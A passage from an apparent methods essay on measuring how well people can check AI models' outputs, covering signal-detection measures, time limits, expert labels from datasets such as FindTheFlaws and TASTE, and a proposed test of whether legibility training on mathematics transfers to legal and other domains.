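c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(85%) is about 1.04.

Suppose people check the outputs of two models, with these results:

| | Correct outputs accepted | False acceptance rate | Balanced accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85% | 30% | 77.5% | 1.56 | −0.26 |
| Model B | 95% | 50% | 72.5% | 1.64 | −0.82 |

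People told correct outputs from wrong ones about as well for both models, but they accepted model B's outputs more readily, which made balanced accuracy 5 points lower for B. With a neutral threshold, the same sensitivities would give balanced accuracies of 78.2% for A and 79.5% for B. The lower accuracy still matters to anyone who relies on these checkers, because they accepted half of model B's wrong outputs. Making the checkers more cautious may fix this, while clearer writing might not help. Model B's style may also be more persuasive, but detecting that would require further controls.

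The formula for d′ assumes that impressions vary equally for correct and incorrect outputs. If they don't, d′ can change when only the threshold moves. Asking for a confidence rating with each judgement lets researchers calculate H and F at several thresholds and compare the resulting curves.

Researchers have confused bias with sensitivity before. Bad News is an online game meant to teach players to recognise misinformation. *Re-examining the bad news game* describes how Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed the experiments on it. In all but two cases, the game had made players more inclined to call headlines false without making them better at telling true from false. Counting only the false headlines players caught would have made the game look successful.

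A time limit can affect sensitivity and bias differently. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) analysed judgements by 760 Americans, who each saw 16 true and 16 false headlines. About half, chosen at random, had six seconds per headline, slightly less than the median response time of 6.9 seconds in a pilot, and the rest had no limit. Accuracy was 72.7% without the limit and 69.6% with it. Estimated sensitivity fell from 1.44 to 1.17, but there was no credible change in bias.

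Kirchner and colleagues reported overall accuracy but not H and F separately, so it's unclear whether people became worse at telling the correctness-only model's right solutions from its wrong ones, or only more likely to accept or to reject solutions in general.

### Tests with too few correct outputs

Sensitivity can't be estimated without enough correct outputs. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a solution's display format affects how well people check it. They showed undergraduates solutions to grade-school problems as plain text or in one of three interactive formats. Each of the 125 students included in the analysis used one format and judged ten solutions without a time limit.

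| Format | Judgements that were right | Faulty steps located | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Highlighted text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Lines of simplified code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Diagram of linked steps | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

Each student judged ten solutions, nine of which were wrong. Someone who answered "incorrect" every time would have scored 90%, more than the average for any format. A format could therefore raise scores just by making students more suspicious. Suppose students accept 80% of correct solutions and 28% of wrong ones, for a score of 72.8%. If they became more suspicious but no better or worse at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, they might accept 60% of correct solutions and 12% of wrong ones. Their score would rise to about 85%, although their balanced accuracy would fall from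 76% to 74%.

The students also had to name the faulty step, which they couldn't do from suspicion alone. Solutions had four to seven steps, so a random choice would be right at most a quarter of the time. The interactive formats therefore probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because a student who half-noticed a faulty step but accepted the solution got no credit for noticing. Zhou and colleagues report the same test statistic, 13.12, for accuracy, for locating errors and for time, so at least two of the three are probably misprints. No two formats differed significantly in time.

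The researchers chose a lopsided mix of correct and wrong solutions because they wanted every student to see nine kinds of error, and adding nine correct solutions would have made the session tiring. They could have avoided both the imbalance and a tiring session by showing each student five correct solutions and five wrong ones, and rotating the kinds of error among students.

Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, had a similar shortage of correct outputs. They studied image-describing models, which sometimes mention things the image contradicts. Sixty-five volunteers judged claims about images, with five people per claim and 20 seconds per judgement. The researchers used the share of people who judged a claim correctly as a measure of how easy it was to check. They then trained one model with rewards for correct answers alone and another with an added penalty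 for errors, which was larger on questions people had found hard to check.

Ten other people then judged 100 false sentences from each model without knowing which model had written them.

| Model | Accuracy on test questions | False sentences caught | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60.7% | 70.0% | 12.4 s |
| Trained for correctness | 77.3% | 60.0% | 13.2 s |
| Trained with the added penalty | 79.0% | 77.2% | 11.8 s |

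As in the 2024 experiment, training for correctness alone made a model more accurate and its outputs harder to check. The researchers included only one true sentence for every ten false ones and left the true sentences out of the results. The false acceptance rates were 30.0%, 40.0% and 22.8%, but without the acceptance rates for true sentences, these figures don't show whether sensitivity changed.

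The models also made different errors. Correctness training may have removed the obvious ones. If a model stops describing a cloudy sky as clear but still wrongly calls a boat wooden, people will catch a smaller share of its errors, even though it writes about boats as it did before. The added penalty could have the opposite effect by removing errors that are hard to see. That would help users, but it wouldn't mean the model had learned to write more clearly. Kirchner and colleagues' comparison has the same weakness, because it also used each model's own errors. Planting the same errors in every model's outputs would fix this.

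### Choosing the time limit

Judgements at a single time limit show only one point on a curve. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, a review of research on quick decisions, describes the curve by three quantities: the time people need before they do better than guessing, the rate at which they then improve, and the level at which they stop improving. A common equation for it, which appears in *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer*, is

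d′(t) = λ[1 − e^(−β(t − δ))] for t > δ, and 0 otherwise

Here δ is the time before people do better than guessing, β is the rate at which they improve, and λ is the final level they reach. For example, people might start to do better than guessing after 10 seconds with two models (δ = 10) and eventually check both equally well (λ = 2), but improve faster with one model's clear solutions (β = 0.05) than with the other's dense ones (β = 0.02).

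| Time | d′ for the clear model | d′ for the dense model |
|---|---|---|
| 15 s | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 45 s | 1.65 | 1.01 |
| 180 s | 2.00 | 1.93 |

Testing only at three minutes would suggest that the models were about equally legible, while testing only at 45 seconds would show a large difference but not whether more time would remove it. Heitz gives a real example in which people with high and low working memory capacity started and ended equally accurate on a visual task but improved at different rates in between.

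Testing at several limits solves this problem. Heitz says three are enough to describe the curve mathematically, although many researchers use five to eight. The limits should span the range of times people take without one, because very short limits produce guesses and very long ones have no effect. Zhou and colleagues' students averaged about a minute per solution without a limit, so 45 seconds probably cuts many people short on similar problems. A sensible set might be 20, 45, 90 and 180 seconds, in random order.

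People don't always use all the time they're given. In *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations*, Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave people 15 seconds to find the wrong word in a description of an image. Only 20% caught the false claim that a boat was made of wood, and the median response took 2.3 seconds, so a longer limit would hardly have helped. Researchers can instead make people wait for a signal before answering, so that everyone spends about the same time on each output.

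How a study handles late answers also affects its result. Kirchner and colleagues told people to guess, Sultan and colleagues dropped the 2% of judgements that came after six seconds, and the November image study counted a missing answer as wrong. Counting missing answers as wrong mixes slowness with poor judgement. Requiring a guess and reporting how many people ran out of time separates the two.

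### Length and the choice of problems

The correctness-only model's solutions grew longer during training, so people may not have had time to finish reading them, however well they were written. At 240 words a minute, a person can read 180 words in 45 seconds. Length isn't always harmful, though. In OpenAI's example about Shawna's father, the starting model's solution is two sentences long, while the helpful prover's solution in the fifth round is nine.

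Researchers could run the test once with a fixed time limit and once with a limit proportional to the output's length. The fixed limit shows how accurately a busy reader can check each model's outputs. The proportional limit shows whether the writing is easier to check relative to its length. If accuracy improved only under the fixed limit, that would suggest that legibility training mostly taught the model to be brief. Brevity could still be useful, but its transfer to another domain would be less interesting.

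Leaving out problems that a model always or never solves can also bias the comparison. As a model improves, it solves the easy problems every time, so they are excluded. If Kirchner and colleagues applied this rule to each model separately, people checked the correctness-only model's solutions on harder problems than the starting model's, and that difference in difficulty would explain part of the fall in their accuracy. They grouped solutions by how often the model got the problem right, but this only partly helps, because a problem that a strong model solves half the time is harder than one that a weak model solves half the time. The remedy is to compare models only on problems for which each produced both a correct and an incorrect solution, and to report how many problems this removes.

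Excluding people who score near chance carries a similar risk, because unreadable solutions push everyone's scores towards chance. Only four of the 75 people were excluded, so the effect is probably small. A safer rule is to exclude people who fail separate attention checks, as Sultan and colleagues did.

### What 45 seconds would mean for a legal memo

The same time limit won't suit both school mathematics and law. Reading a 3,000-word memo once at 240 words a minute takes twelve and a half minutes, so after 45 seconds a checker would still be on the first page. Law also doesn't need such a short limit to stop checkers from redoing the work. Solving a school problem takes little longer than checking its solution, but researching a legal question from scratch might take a lawyer days, so a two-hour limit would be short enough.

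Too short a time limit would be a bigger problem in law than in mathematics. Everything needed to check a school math problem is on the page, but a checker has to look up a statute to find out that a memo relies on a repealed one. Without time for that, people would judge only whether the memo sounds right. Kirchner and colleagues ruled out all outside help, but people checking legal memos should have access to the cited sources and enough time to open at least some of them.

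One way to set the time limits is to run a pilot without them, as Sultan and colleagues did, and choose several limits around the times people take. For a full memo, these might be 15 minutes, 45 minutes and two hours. A half-page opinion on a single contract clause might need only a few minutes and would be the closest match to the original test.

The curves of accuracy against time may also differ in shape between tasks. Given enough time, most adults can correctly check even an unclear solution to a school problem, so legibility mainly affects how quickly they do it. People without legal training may never check legal work as accurately, however long they have. A clear memo that cites the statute to look up could raise the accuracy they eventually reach, and a test with only short time limits would not show this benefit.

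With a 45-second limit, 15,983 judgements take at most 200 hours. At half an hour each, they would take about 8,000 hours, so a test on legal memos would have to use far fewer judgements.

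## Using expert labels as ground truth in held-out domains

Researchers can score people's verdicts on legal memos only if someone knows which memos are right, no matter how long people spend checking them. Grade-school math problems come with an answer key, but contract lawyers have to judge whether an opinion on early termination of a contract is right.

The experiment would train two models on the same mathematics problems, one for legibility and the other, as a control, for correctness alone. Both models would then write opinions on the same contract questions. Lawyers would label each opinion correct or incorrect, and people without legal training would judge the same opinions under a time limit, without seeing the labels. If the non-experts agreed with the lawyers more often on the legibility-trained model's opinions, that would be evidence that legibility had carried over to contracts.

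Nobody knows in advance which opinions are wrong, so the lawyers have to grade more of them than the test needs. If a model is right 80% of the time, they must grade about 500 opinions to find 100 wrong ones.

### Labels used only for scoring

Contract law is still a held-out domain after lawyers label the opinions, because neither model learns from the labels. The labels also couldn't support prover-verifier training, which produces new solutions in every round. In mathematics, an answer key can be used to mark any number of new solutions automatically, but a lawyer's label applies to only one opinion, so a lawyer would have to judge each new one.

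Labels can still leak into the models through the researchers' choices. If the researchers save ten versions of the legibility-trained model and report the one whose opinions non-experts judged most accurately, they have fitted the model to the lawyers' labels, even though no label entered the reward. To prevent this, they should fix both models and their prompts before the lawyers start labeling, and run any pilot on separate questions.

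### FindTheFlaws

The closest existing material is *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a collection of long, expert-labelled solutions to hard questions. In most of its datasets, experts also described what was wrong with the flawed solutions. One dataset concerns Lojban, a constructed language that few people know.

| Dataset | Material | Solutions | Marked reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
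| Adversarial MedQA | Medical exam questions | 319 | 222 (70%) |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Graduate-level science | 396 | 382 (96%) |
| Modified TheoremQA | Mathematics, physics, finance and related fields | 190 | 190 (100%) |
| Python650 | Arguments about whether a program works | 1,296 | 1,266 (98%) |
| CELS Law | US contract and evidence law | 40 | 40 (100%) |
| CELS Lojban | Lojban grammar | 192 | 120 (63%) |
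| CELS Surgery | Surgical cases | 220 | 212 (96%) |

Overall, 2,432 of the 2,653 solutions are marked reliable, or about 92%. Coding supplies half of that total, which obscures the lower shares in medicine and Lojban. The meaning of "reliable" also varies by dataset. A medical question counts as reliable if at least one of two clinicians chose the same answer as the exam's key. The 72 excluded Lojban solutions belong to 18 questions for which one reviewer argued that neither answer was grammatical. Every legal solution is marked reliable, even though the reviewing attorneys did not agree on about a fifth of the individual sentences.

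In the longer 2025 version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues describe where the flaws came from. The medical flaws are GPT-4's own mistakes on exam questions, and the researchers chose a set in which 80% of its answers were wrong. In science, GPT-4 drafted wrong solutions, and experts revised 165 of the 198 drafts to make them more likely to fool a non-expert with internet access. For TheoremQA, GPT-4 inserted errors into solutions written by experts, and the researchers checked each one. For Python650, GPT-4 inserted bugs into working programs, then wrote one argument that each program worked and one that it didn't. In the three CELS datasets, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued for both answers to questions with two possible answers, and experts marked every sentence. The experts for the law questions were six licensed US attorneys.

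The clinicians reported a median of 29 minutes per medical question. Kirchner and colleagues added 100,000 problems for their mathematics training. At the clinicians' rate, grading one solution to each of that many problems would take about 48,000 hours.

Recchia and colleagues then tested eight models, released in 2024 and 2025, as checkers. The table shows the best model's score on each task next to the score of experts who hadn't supplied the labels.

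| Material | Verdict score, best model | Verdict score, experts | Flaws named, best model | Flaws named, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
| Science | 0.80 | – | 69% | – |
| TheoremQA | 0.87 | – | 87% | – |
| Programs | 0.98 | 0.98 | – | – |
| Arguments about programs | 0.97 | 0.89 | 77% | 60% |
| Law | 0.90 | 0.91 | 82% | 59% |
| Lojban | 0.90 | 0.92 | 87% | 87% |
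| Surgery | 0.94 | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |

The verdict score, F1, combines the share of correct solutions that a checker accepts with the share of accepted solutions that are correct. It depends on how many of the solutions are correct to begin with, so someone who accepted every solution would score 0.44 in medicine and 0.67 in science. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of flawed ones rejected, is easier to compare across domains. The outside clinicians accepted 92% of the correct medical answers and 56% of the flawed ones, for a balanced accuracy of 68%.

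FindTheFlaws alone can't test legibility training, because no legibility-trained model wrote its solutions. But researchers could reuse its questions and use its labelled solutions to screen experts before hiring them.

### Rejecting a solution and naming its flaw

A checker can reject a wrong solution for a bad reason. In the 2025 version, Recchia and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, rejected 96% of the flawed science solutions but identified the expert-labeled error in only 53% of those solutions. At least 81 of its 183 correct rejections were therefore based on something other than that error. The model also tended to reject solutions in general, accepting only 38% of the correct ones.

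A person may also reject a wrong legal opinion because they already believe that any contract can be ended with a month's notice, in which case the opinion's clarity contributes nothing. A reader who objects that the opinion relies on clause 12, which applies only to the supplier, has found the error in the text. Guessing produces a correct verdict half the time but almost never a correct description of the flaw, so naming the flaw is stronger evidence of checkability than a correct verdict alone.

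Naming the error is also harder to score. A Claude model decided whether two descriptions named the same error, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have favoured some styles of explanation. Even an attorney who hadn't supplied the labels named the labelled flaw in only 59% of the faulty legal sentences, so a non-expert's score of 40% is better than it looks. Some of the disagreement arises when a text has several faults and two experts pick different ones. To allow for this, researchers can ask several lawyers to list every fault they find, then give non-experts credit for naming any fault on the list. Non-experts still need to judge correct opinions as well, because someone who objects to everything will name some real flaws.

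### How label errors shrink a gain

Suppose non-experts' verdicts are right with probability a, and a share e of the expert labels are wrong at random. A right verdict matches the label when the label is right, and a wrong verdict matches it when the label is wrong. The measured accuracy is therefore

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a more general formula, in which experts can err more often on one kind of answer than on the other. If experts mislabel 15% of each kind of answer, a checker with a true accuracy of 70% would score 64%, and one with 80% would score 71%, so a 10-point gain would look like 7 points. A perfect checker would score only 85%.

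Researchers who know e can recover the true gain by dividing the measured gain by 1 − 2e. The correction also magnifies the random error, so detecting the gain still takes more than twice as many judgements as with perfect labels.

Shrinkage from label error can look like a failure to transfer. If legibility training produces a measured gain in checking of 10 points in mathematics, where the key is nearly perfect, and 7 points in contract law, where 15% of the labels are wrong, label error accounts for the entire 30% difference. The transfer ratio avoids this problem because it compares two gains in the same domain, which shrink by the same factor.

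Agreement between experts gives a rough estimate of their error rate, e. If two experts are equally reliable and make independent mistakes, they agree with probability A = (1 − e)² + e², so 1 − 2e = √(2A − 1). A majority vote among three such experts reduces a 15% error rate to about 6%, and a true 10-point gain then appears as 8.8 points.

Label errors that mostly go in one direction can make a real gain look like a loss, rather than just shrinking it. The outside clinicians in FindTheFlaws accepted 56% of the flawed medical answers. If one of them had supplied the labels, most flawed answers would have been labelled as correct, and non-experts who rejected a flawed answer would usually have been marked wrong. Getting better at catching flawed answers would then have lowered their measured accuracy. The researchers chose unusually hard questions, so labels for routine medical advice should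 be more accurate.

### When experts disagree about quality

Experts often disagree about research plans even after reading them carefully. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) introduces a test of whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers in the field scored 135 proposals written by a model, with four researchers per proposal. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

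Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched other researchers' preferences 53% of the time, barely above chance. When researchers held a preference with strong confidence after discussion, people outside the discussion agreed with it 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale, which left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%.

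That estimate is uncertain. It comes from the 85 pairs without ties, and for most of them it combines scores from different people, because often no single outside researcher had scored both proposals. Agreement was 83% on the pairs where one had, but there were only 50 of these. Four proposals also dominated the original 166 pairs, so Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to ten pairs. They found that other ways of choosing which pairs to drop gave estimates between 70% and 82%.

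The next table applies the formula for A to these figures and to agreement rates from three FindTheFlaws datasets. The rates are for whole programs in Python650 and for individual sentences in the Lojban and surgery datasets.

| Labels | Agreement | Implied label error | How a 10-point gain would look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a program works | 96.6% | 2% | 9.7 points |
| Sentences about Lojban | 84.1% | 9% | 8.3 points |
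| Sentences about surgery | 79.9% | 11% | 7.7 points |
| TASTE, final pairs | 77% | 13% | 7.3 points |
| TASTE, confident preferences after discussion | 68% | 20% | 6.0 points |
| TASTE, all preferences before discussion | 53% | 38% | 2.4 points |

These figures are rough. The final TASTE labels are probably more accurate than the 13% error rate suggests, since the outside researchers who validated them didn't have to be confident. But experts who share a mistake will agree with each other, which makes the labels look more accurate than they are.

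The formula also assumes that each pair has a right answer. Baig and colleagues analysed the discussions and traced 17% of the disagreements to someone misreading a proposal and 9% to someone not knowing about earlier work. More time would fix many of those. But 23% came from different expectations about, for example, whether a technique would work, and 21% from different views of how much importance, tractability and novelty should count. Two researchers could still disagree on those grounds after studying a proposal for a week. A legibility test would then partly measure whether non-experts had come to share the preferences of ten particular people.

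TASTE could still be adapted for a legibility test. A model would recommend one proposal from each pair and give its reasons, and non-experts would accept or reject the recommendation. But the best model in the August 2026 paper, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal only 60% of the time. A model that knew the answer for a fifth of the pairs and guessed the rest would do equally well, and two thirds of its correct recommendations would be lucky guesses with no sound reasoning to check. If legibility training produced no gain here, that would be weak evidence on whether it transfers to law or medicine.

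### Experts swayed by clear writing

Random errors in expert labels hide a real gain from legibility training, while errors that experts share with non-experts can make a gain appear where there is none. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats labelling mistakes as structured and predictable. In a legibility experiment, the danger would be clear prose that persuades both the expert labeller, such as a lawyer, and the non-expert to accept a wrong answer.

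Say each model writes 100 wrong opinions, and non-experts accept 30 from each. The lawyers label all of the control model's wrong opinions incorrect, so its false acceptance rate is 30%. The legibility-trained model writes so well that the lawyers label 15 of the 30 opinions the non-experts accepted as correct. Non-experts therefore accepted 15 of the 85 opinions labelled incorrect, a measured false acceptance rate of 18%, even though they accepted as many wrong opinions from this model as from the control.

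Expert labels may also shift with what the experts have been told. Partway through the medical grading for FindTheFlaws, Recchia and colleagues warned the clinicians that the model did badly on these questions. One clinician, who graded the whole set, agreed with the model on 69% of questions before the warning and 58% afterwards. The questions before and after the warning were different, so the warning may not explain the drop, and the other clinicians' agreement hardly changed. Still, lawyers might grade opinions differently if they guessed which ones came from the "clear" model.

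Hiding which model wrote each opinion helps, but the writing can still sway the lawyers. To limit this, they can answer each contract question themselves before reading any opinion on it. An assistant can also reduce every opinion to a plain list of claims and citations for the lawyers to grade instead. The list would hide some flaws in how the claims connect, so the lawyers should grade a sample in both forms. If they accept more of the originals, the researchers should find out whether the lists left something out or the prose persuaded the lawyers.

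### Keeping only the questions experts agree on

Dropping disputed items makes labels cleaner. In one part of the surgery dataset, the two reviewers agreed on 168 of 204 sentences. Three other clinicians judged the same material, and their majority verdict matched the reviewers' on 91% of those 168 sentences.

Using only contract questions on which every lawyer agrees narrows the result, because the law on those questions is probably settled. Clients also need advice on questions where the law is unsettled, which the experiment wouldn't test.

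Filtering can also bias the comparison between models. If clear writing helps lawyers agree, more of the legibility-trained model's difficult opinions will pass the filter. Non-experts will then judge harder opinions from that model than from the control, which could hide a real gain. Researchers can avoid this bias by filtering questions before anyone sees an opinion. Lawyers answer each question independently, and the researchers keep the questions on which the lawyers agree, with both models' opinions on every one. The disputed questions can form a separate group, in which a non-expert's verdict earns credit equal to the share of lawyers who gave the same verdict.

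### Right conclusions with faulty reasoning

An opinion can reach the right conclusion through a bad argument. In Python650, programmers found problems in 323 of the 648 arguments that reached the right conclusion about whether a program worked. If lawyers label only the conclusion, non-experts will lose points for noticing a false step, as may have happened to Kirchner and colleagues' contractors.

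Experts also struggle to agree on flaws of this kind. When Recchia and colleagues used such arguments as a separate test, the best model named the labelled problem 40% of the time and a second programmer did so 26% of the time. In most cases, only one of the two programmers had noticed any problem.

Lawyers should therefore give one label for the conclusion and another for the reasoning, marking individual sentences, as the CELS reviewers did. Non-experts would also label both. The main comparison could use opinions whose conclusion and reasoning are both sound or both faulty, with the mixed ones reported separately.

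### Questions the models have already seen

The legal questions in FindTheFlaws come from a published guide to the bar exam, and the surgical ones come from a textbook. If both models had been trained on the textbook's explanation and reproduced it, their answers would be equally clear, which would hide a real difference in legibility. A small model used as the checker might also have memorized the answer and not need the text. For the medical questions, the researchers confirmed that no answer appeared on the first page of Google results. This makes it harder for human checkers to look answers up, but it doesn't show that the answers were absent from the models' training data.

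The strongest models also now make few mistakes on older tests. The best reported scores on GPQA, the source of the science questions in FindTheFlaws, rose from 39% in late 2023 to 92% two years later, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems*. If a model scores 92%, experts would have to grade about 1,250 of its answers to find 100 wrong ones.

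New questions solve both problems for a while. OpenAI published 160 FrontierScience questions and held back the rest to check for contamination. A legibility experiment could likewise compare its gain on published and unpublished questions. Lawyers could also change one fact in a well-known case so that the correct answer is different. A model that had memorised the original would give the wrong answer, and the court's opinion would show non-experts the reasoning for the original case rather than the one they were asked about.

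## Ordering domains by how easily answers can be verified

Suppose an experiment finds that legibility training on mathematics produces no gain on contract opinions. The gain may disappear on any task outside mathematics, or only on tasks whose checkers need to know some law. Testing the same models in several domains where answers are harder to verify than in school mathematics but easier than in law would show where the gain disappears.

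### What settles whether an answer is correct

A domain is verifiable to the extent that the question and the answer contain everything needed to decide whether the answer is correct. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) sorts tasks into three groups. For fully verifiable tasks, a program can quickly decide whether an answer is correct. For ideally verifiable tasks, it can do so if it also has a certificate, a piece of evidence that makes a slow check fast. For example, working out whether three colours are enough for a large map can take very long, but a program can quickly check a finished colouring. For unverifiable tasks, the right verdict depends partly on who is asking, so a fixed checker that gives everyone the same verdict will sometimes be wrong.

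A legible solution works like a certificate because it can make a slow check fast, but it can't resolve a disagreement about what a research plan should achieve.

The following sequence of test domains runs from the most verifiable to the least.

| Domain | What settles correctness | What readers can't get from the page |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric answers | Comparing the number with a key | Nothing |
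| Competition problems | Comparing the answer with a key | Standard theorems |
| Written proofs | A mathematician checking every step | Standard theorems, and a final answer to compare |
| Code with tests | Running the program | How the program behaves when it runs |
| Science questions | A key written by specialists | Facts about the world |
| Legal or medical analysis | Expert labels | Facts, and professional experience |
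| Research proposals | Experts' preferences, which often differ | How the research would turn out |

The domains are ordered by what readers lack when verifying an answer. Ordering them by scoring effort would move code ahead of proofs, because tests run automatically while someone has to read a proof. Scoring can be complicated even in the domains where it takes the least effort. Software that compares mathematical answers has to recognise that 1/2 and 0.5 are the same, and *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) warns that the choice of program can drastically alter results.

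*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* supports putting research proposals last. It compared models trained to predict real decisions, such as which papers a conference accepted, with models that saw only scores on written criteria and automatic checks. The criteria and checks captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61–85% in peer review, humour and creative writing. The paper measures preferences, not correctness, but experts who label research proposals make much the same kind of judgement.

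Researchers can also measure this ordering. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had open models check one another's answers on nine tests. Relative to how often models solved the problems, they checked answers best on school and competition mathematics, Sudoku and a logic task. They did worse on commonsense, science and social science questions, where, Lu and colleagues point out, checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. They also did worse on matrix multiplication, which requires no outside facts, so missing knowledge isn't the only thing that makes checking hard.

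### A gradual decline or a sudden break

In every domain, researchers would measure how much higher people's balanced accuracy is when they check the legibility-trained model's outputs than when they check the control's. The table gives invented gains, in percentage points, for two possible results.

| Domain | Gradual decline (invented) | Sudden break (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric answers | 12 | 12 |
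| Competition problems | 10 | 11 |
| Written proofs | 8 | 11 |
| Code with tests | 7 | 10 |
| Science questions | 5 | 1 |
| Legal or medical analysis | 3 | 0 |
| Research proposals | 1 | 1 |

A gradual decline in the gain from legibility training would suggest that the model learned a mixture of habits, some more specific to mathematics than others. Training on a wider range of domains might then help. In a sudden decline, the gain lasts while readers can check the answer using only the text and disappears once they need outside facts. Giving readers reference material might restore the gain, while more varied training might have no effect.

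If each gain has a standard error of 2 points, the difference between two independent gains has a standard error of about 2.8. The 9-point fall between code and science in the sudden pattern is more than three times that, so it would stand out. But seven domains make six neighbouring pairs, and the largest of six falls can look like a break by chance. Researchers should therefore say in advance where they expect the break.

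Domains aren't evenly spaced in how easily their answers can be verified, and leaving one out can make a gradual decline in the gains from legibility training look sudden. For example, physics problems that mix calculation with facts would fit between code and purely factual questions. Gains also depend on the room for improvement. If people already judge the control's arithmetic correctly 95% of the time, legibility training can add at most 5 percentage points, so researchers should report how accurately people judge the control's answers in every domain.

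The closest data on such a pattern come from models trained to check solutions rather than write them. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took models trained to score each step of a mathematical solution and applied them to college-level multiple-choice questions in many fields. Another model wrote 16 solutions to each question, and the study compared picking the most common answer with weighting each solution's vote by its step scores. With one of the best open scoring models, weighting raised accuracy by 4.8 points in mathematics, 2.9 in physics and 2.0 in chemistry, but only by between 0.2 and 0.7 in biology, psychology, law, history and philosophy.

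The break seems to fall within the sciences, between fields with a lot of calculation and fields with little. The evidence is thin, though. Each field had at most 150 questions, so the difference between mathematics and chemistry is about four questions.

In one comparison, a scoring model trained on many fields achieved a gain of 7.9% in law, while the mathematics-trained model achieved 1.3%. Results may also depend on what the training rewards. *ContextPRM* (2025) reports better results outside mathematics from training a scoring model to judge whether steps fit together instead of whether each is correct.

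A pattern found with one model may not hold for another. In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), a small model trained to score mathematical steps did better on code than one trained only on final results, but worse on science questions. When the models were larger, the one trained to score steps did worse on code and better on science questions.

### Hiding the answer key

Legal memos have no answer key, so researchers can't calculate the transfer ratio for them, but programming problems come with tests that can serve as a key. Researchers can use programming as a hidden-label domain by keeping the tests away from the mathematics-trained models until the final scoring. The experiment would have four steps:

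1. Train one model for legibility on mathematics, and a control for correctness on the same problems.
2. Train a third model for legibility on programming problems, using their tests as the key.
3. Have all three models write programs for new problems, and ask people to judge the programs by reading them, without running them.
4. Run the tests to find out which judgements were right.

This gives both gains in the ratio without any expert labels. The gains still have sampling error, and the tests need to be thorough because a program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input.

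Code also lets researchers test the method they would have to use in law, which is scoring people's judgements against expert labels. Programmers could label programs correct or incorrect without running them, as lawyers would label contract opinions. The researchers would then score people's judgements twice, once against these labels and once against the tests. If the gain from legibility training were much larger when measured with the labels than with the tests, a gain measured with lawyers' labels would be suspect too.

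One objection to using hidden-label domains is that they are likely to resemble mathematics more than the real target does, because fields tend to have answer keys when correctness is easy to settle. A program, like a calculation, consists of exact steps and gives either the right output or the wrong one. A model could learn to write checkable programs and still write legal memos that nobody can check.

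The objection is right that success would be weak evidence. But the same resemblance makes failure informative, because a gain that doesn't reach a neighbouring field is unlikely to reach a distant one. To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose there is a 30% chance that legibility carries over from mathematics to law. The chance that it carries over to code is 90% if it carries over to law and 60% if it doesn't. Success in code would then raise the chance for law to only 39%, while failure would lower it to 10%. Failure is informative only if the model trained on code shows a gain.

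Success would be more convincing in a hidden-label domain closer to the target. Bar and medical exam questions have answer keys, and checking the answers takes outside knowledge. But it is hard to find enough of these questions. Zeng and colleagues used at most 500 training questions per field, whereas Kirchner and colleagues added 100,000 synthetic problems to their mathematics training.

Researchers could also hide the answer key for one branch of mathematics. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model on textbook proofs from each of six fields and tested it on the other five. On average, these models scored 92% as high as models trained in the test field. The scores measure how many problems a model could solve, so they give no evidence about checking. Comparing scores rather than gains also makes transfer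 look better. Suppose an untrained model solves 40% of problems, a model trained elsewhere 46%, and a model trained in the field 50% (invented figures). The ratio of the scores is 0.92, but training elsewhere produced only 60% of the gain.

### What comparisons across domains have found

Roytburg and colleagues define transfer utility as how much a model's reasoning helps a weaker model finish a problem. It was a better predictor of weak models' checking in mathematics and logic than in science. Their appendix also reports how accurately weak models checked the 12 reasoning models' work on competition mathematics (MATH), logic puzzles from law school admission tests (LSAT) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

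The table shows balanced accuracy for Phi-3-Mini, where guessing would score 50%.

| Source of the errors | MATH | LSAT | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted by another model | 86.5% | 64.6% | 56.9% |
| The reasoning models' own | 79.3% | 83.0% | 54.2% |

Science came last both times, close to chance, as one would expect if the small models lacked the facts. Mathematics and logic swapped places, and they did so again with a larger checker, OLMo-3-7B. The order of the domains can therefore depend on where the errors come from, so researchers should use the same source of errors in every domain.

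Roytburg and colleagues also found that the 12 models ranked similarly on transfer utility in all three domains, with an average correlation of 0.81. This is mildly encouraging for transfer across domains, because models whose mathematics is easy to continue tend to write science reasoning that is easy to continue. Length may account for part of this consistency, since longer reasoning tended to score higher and the models' ranking by length was just as stable.

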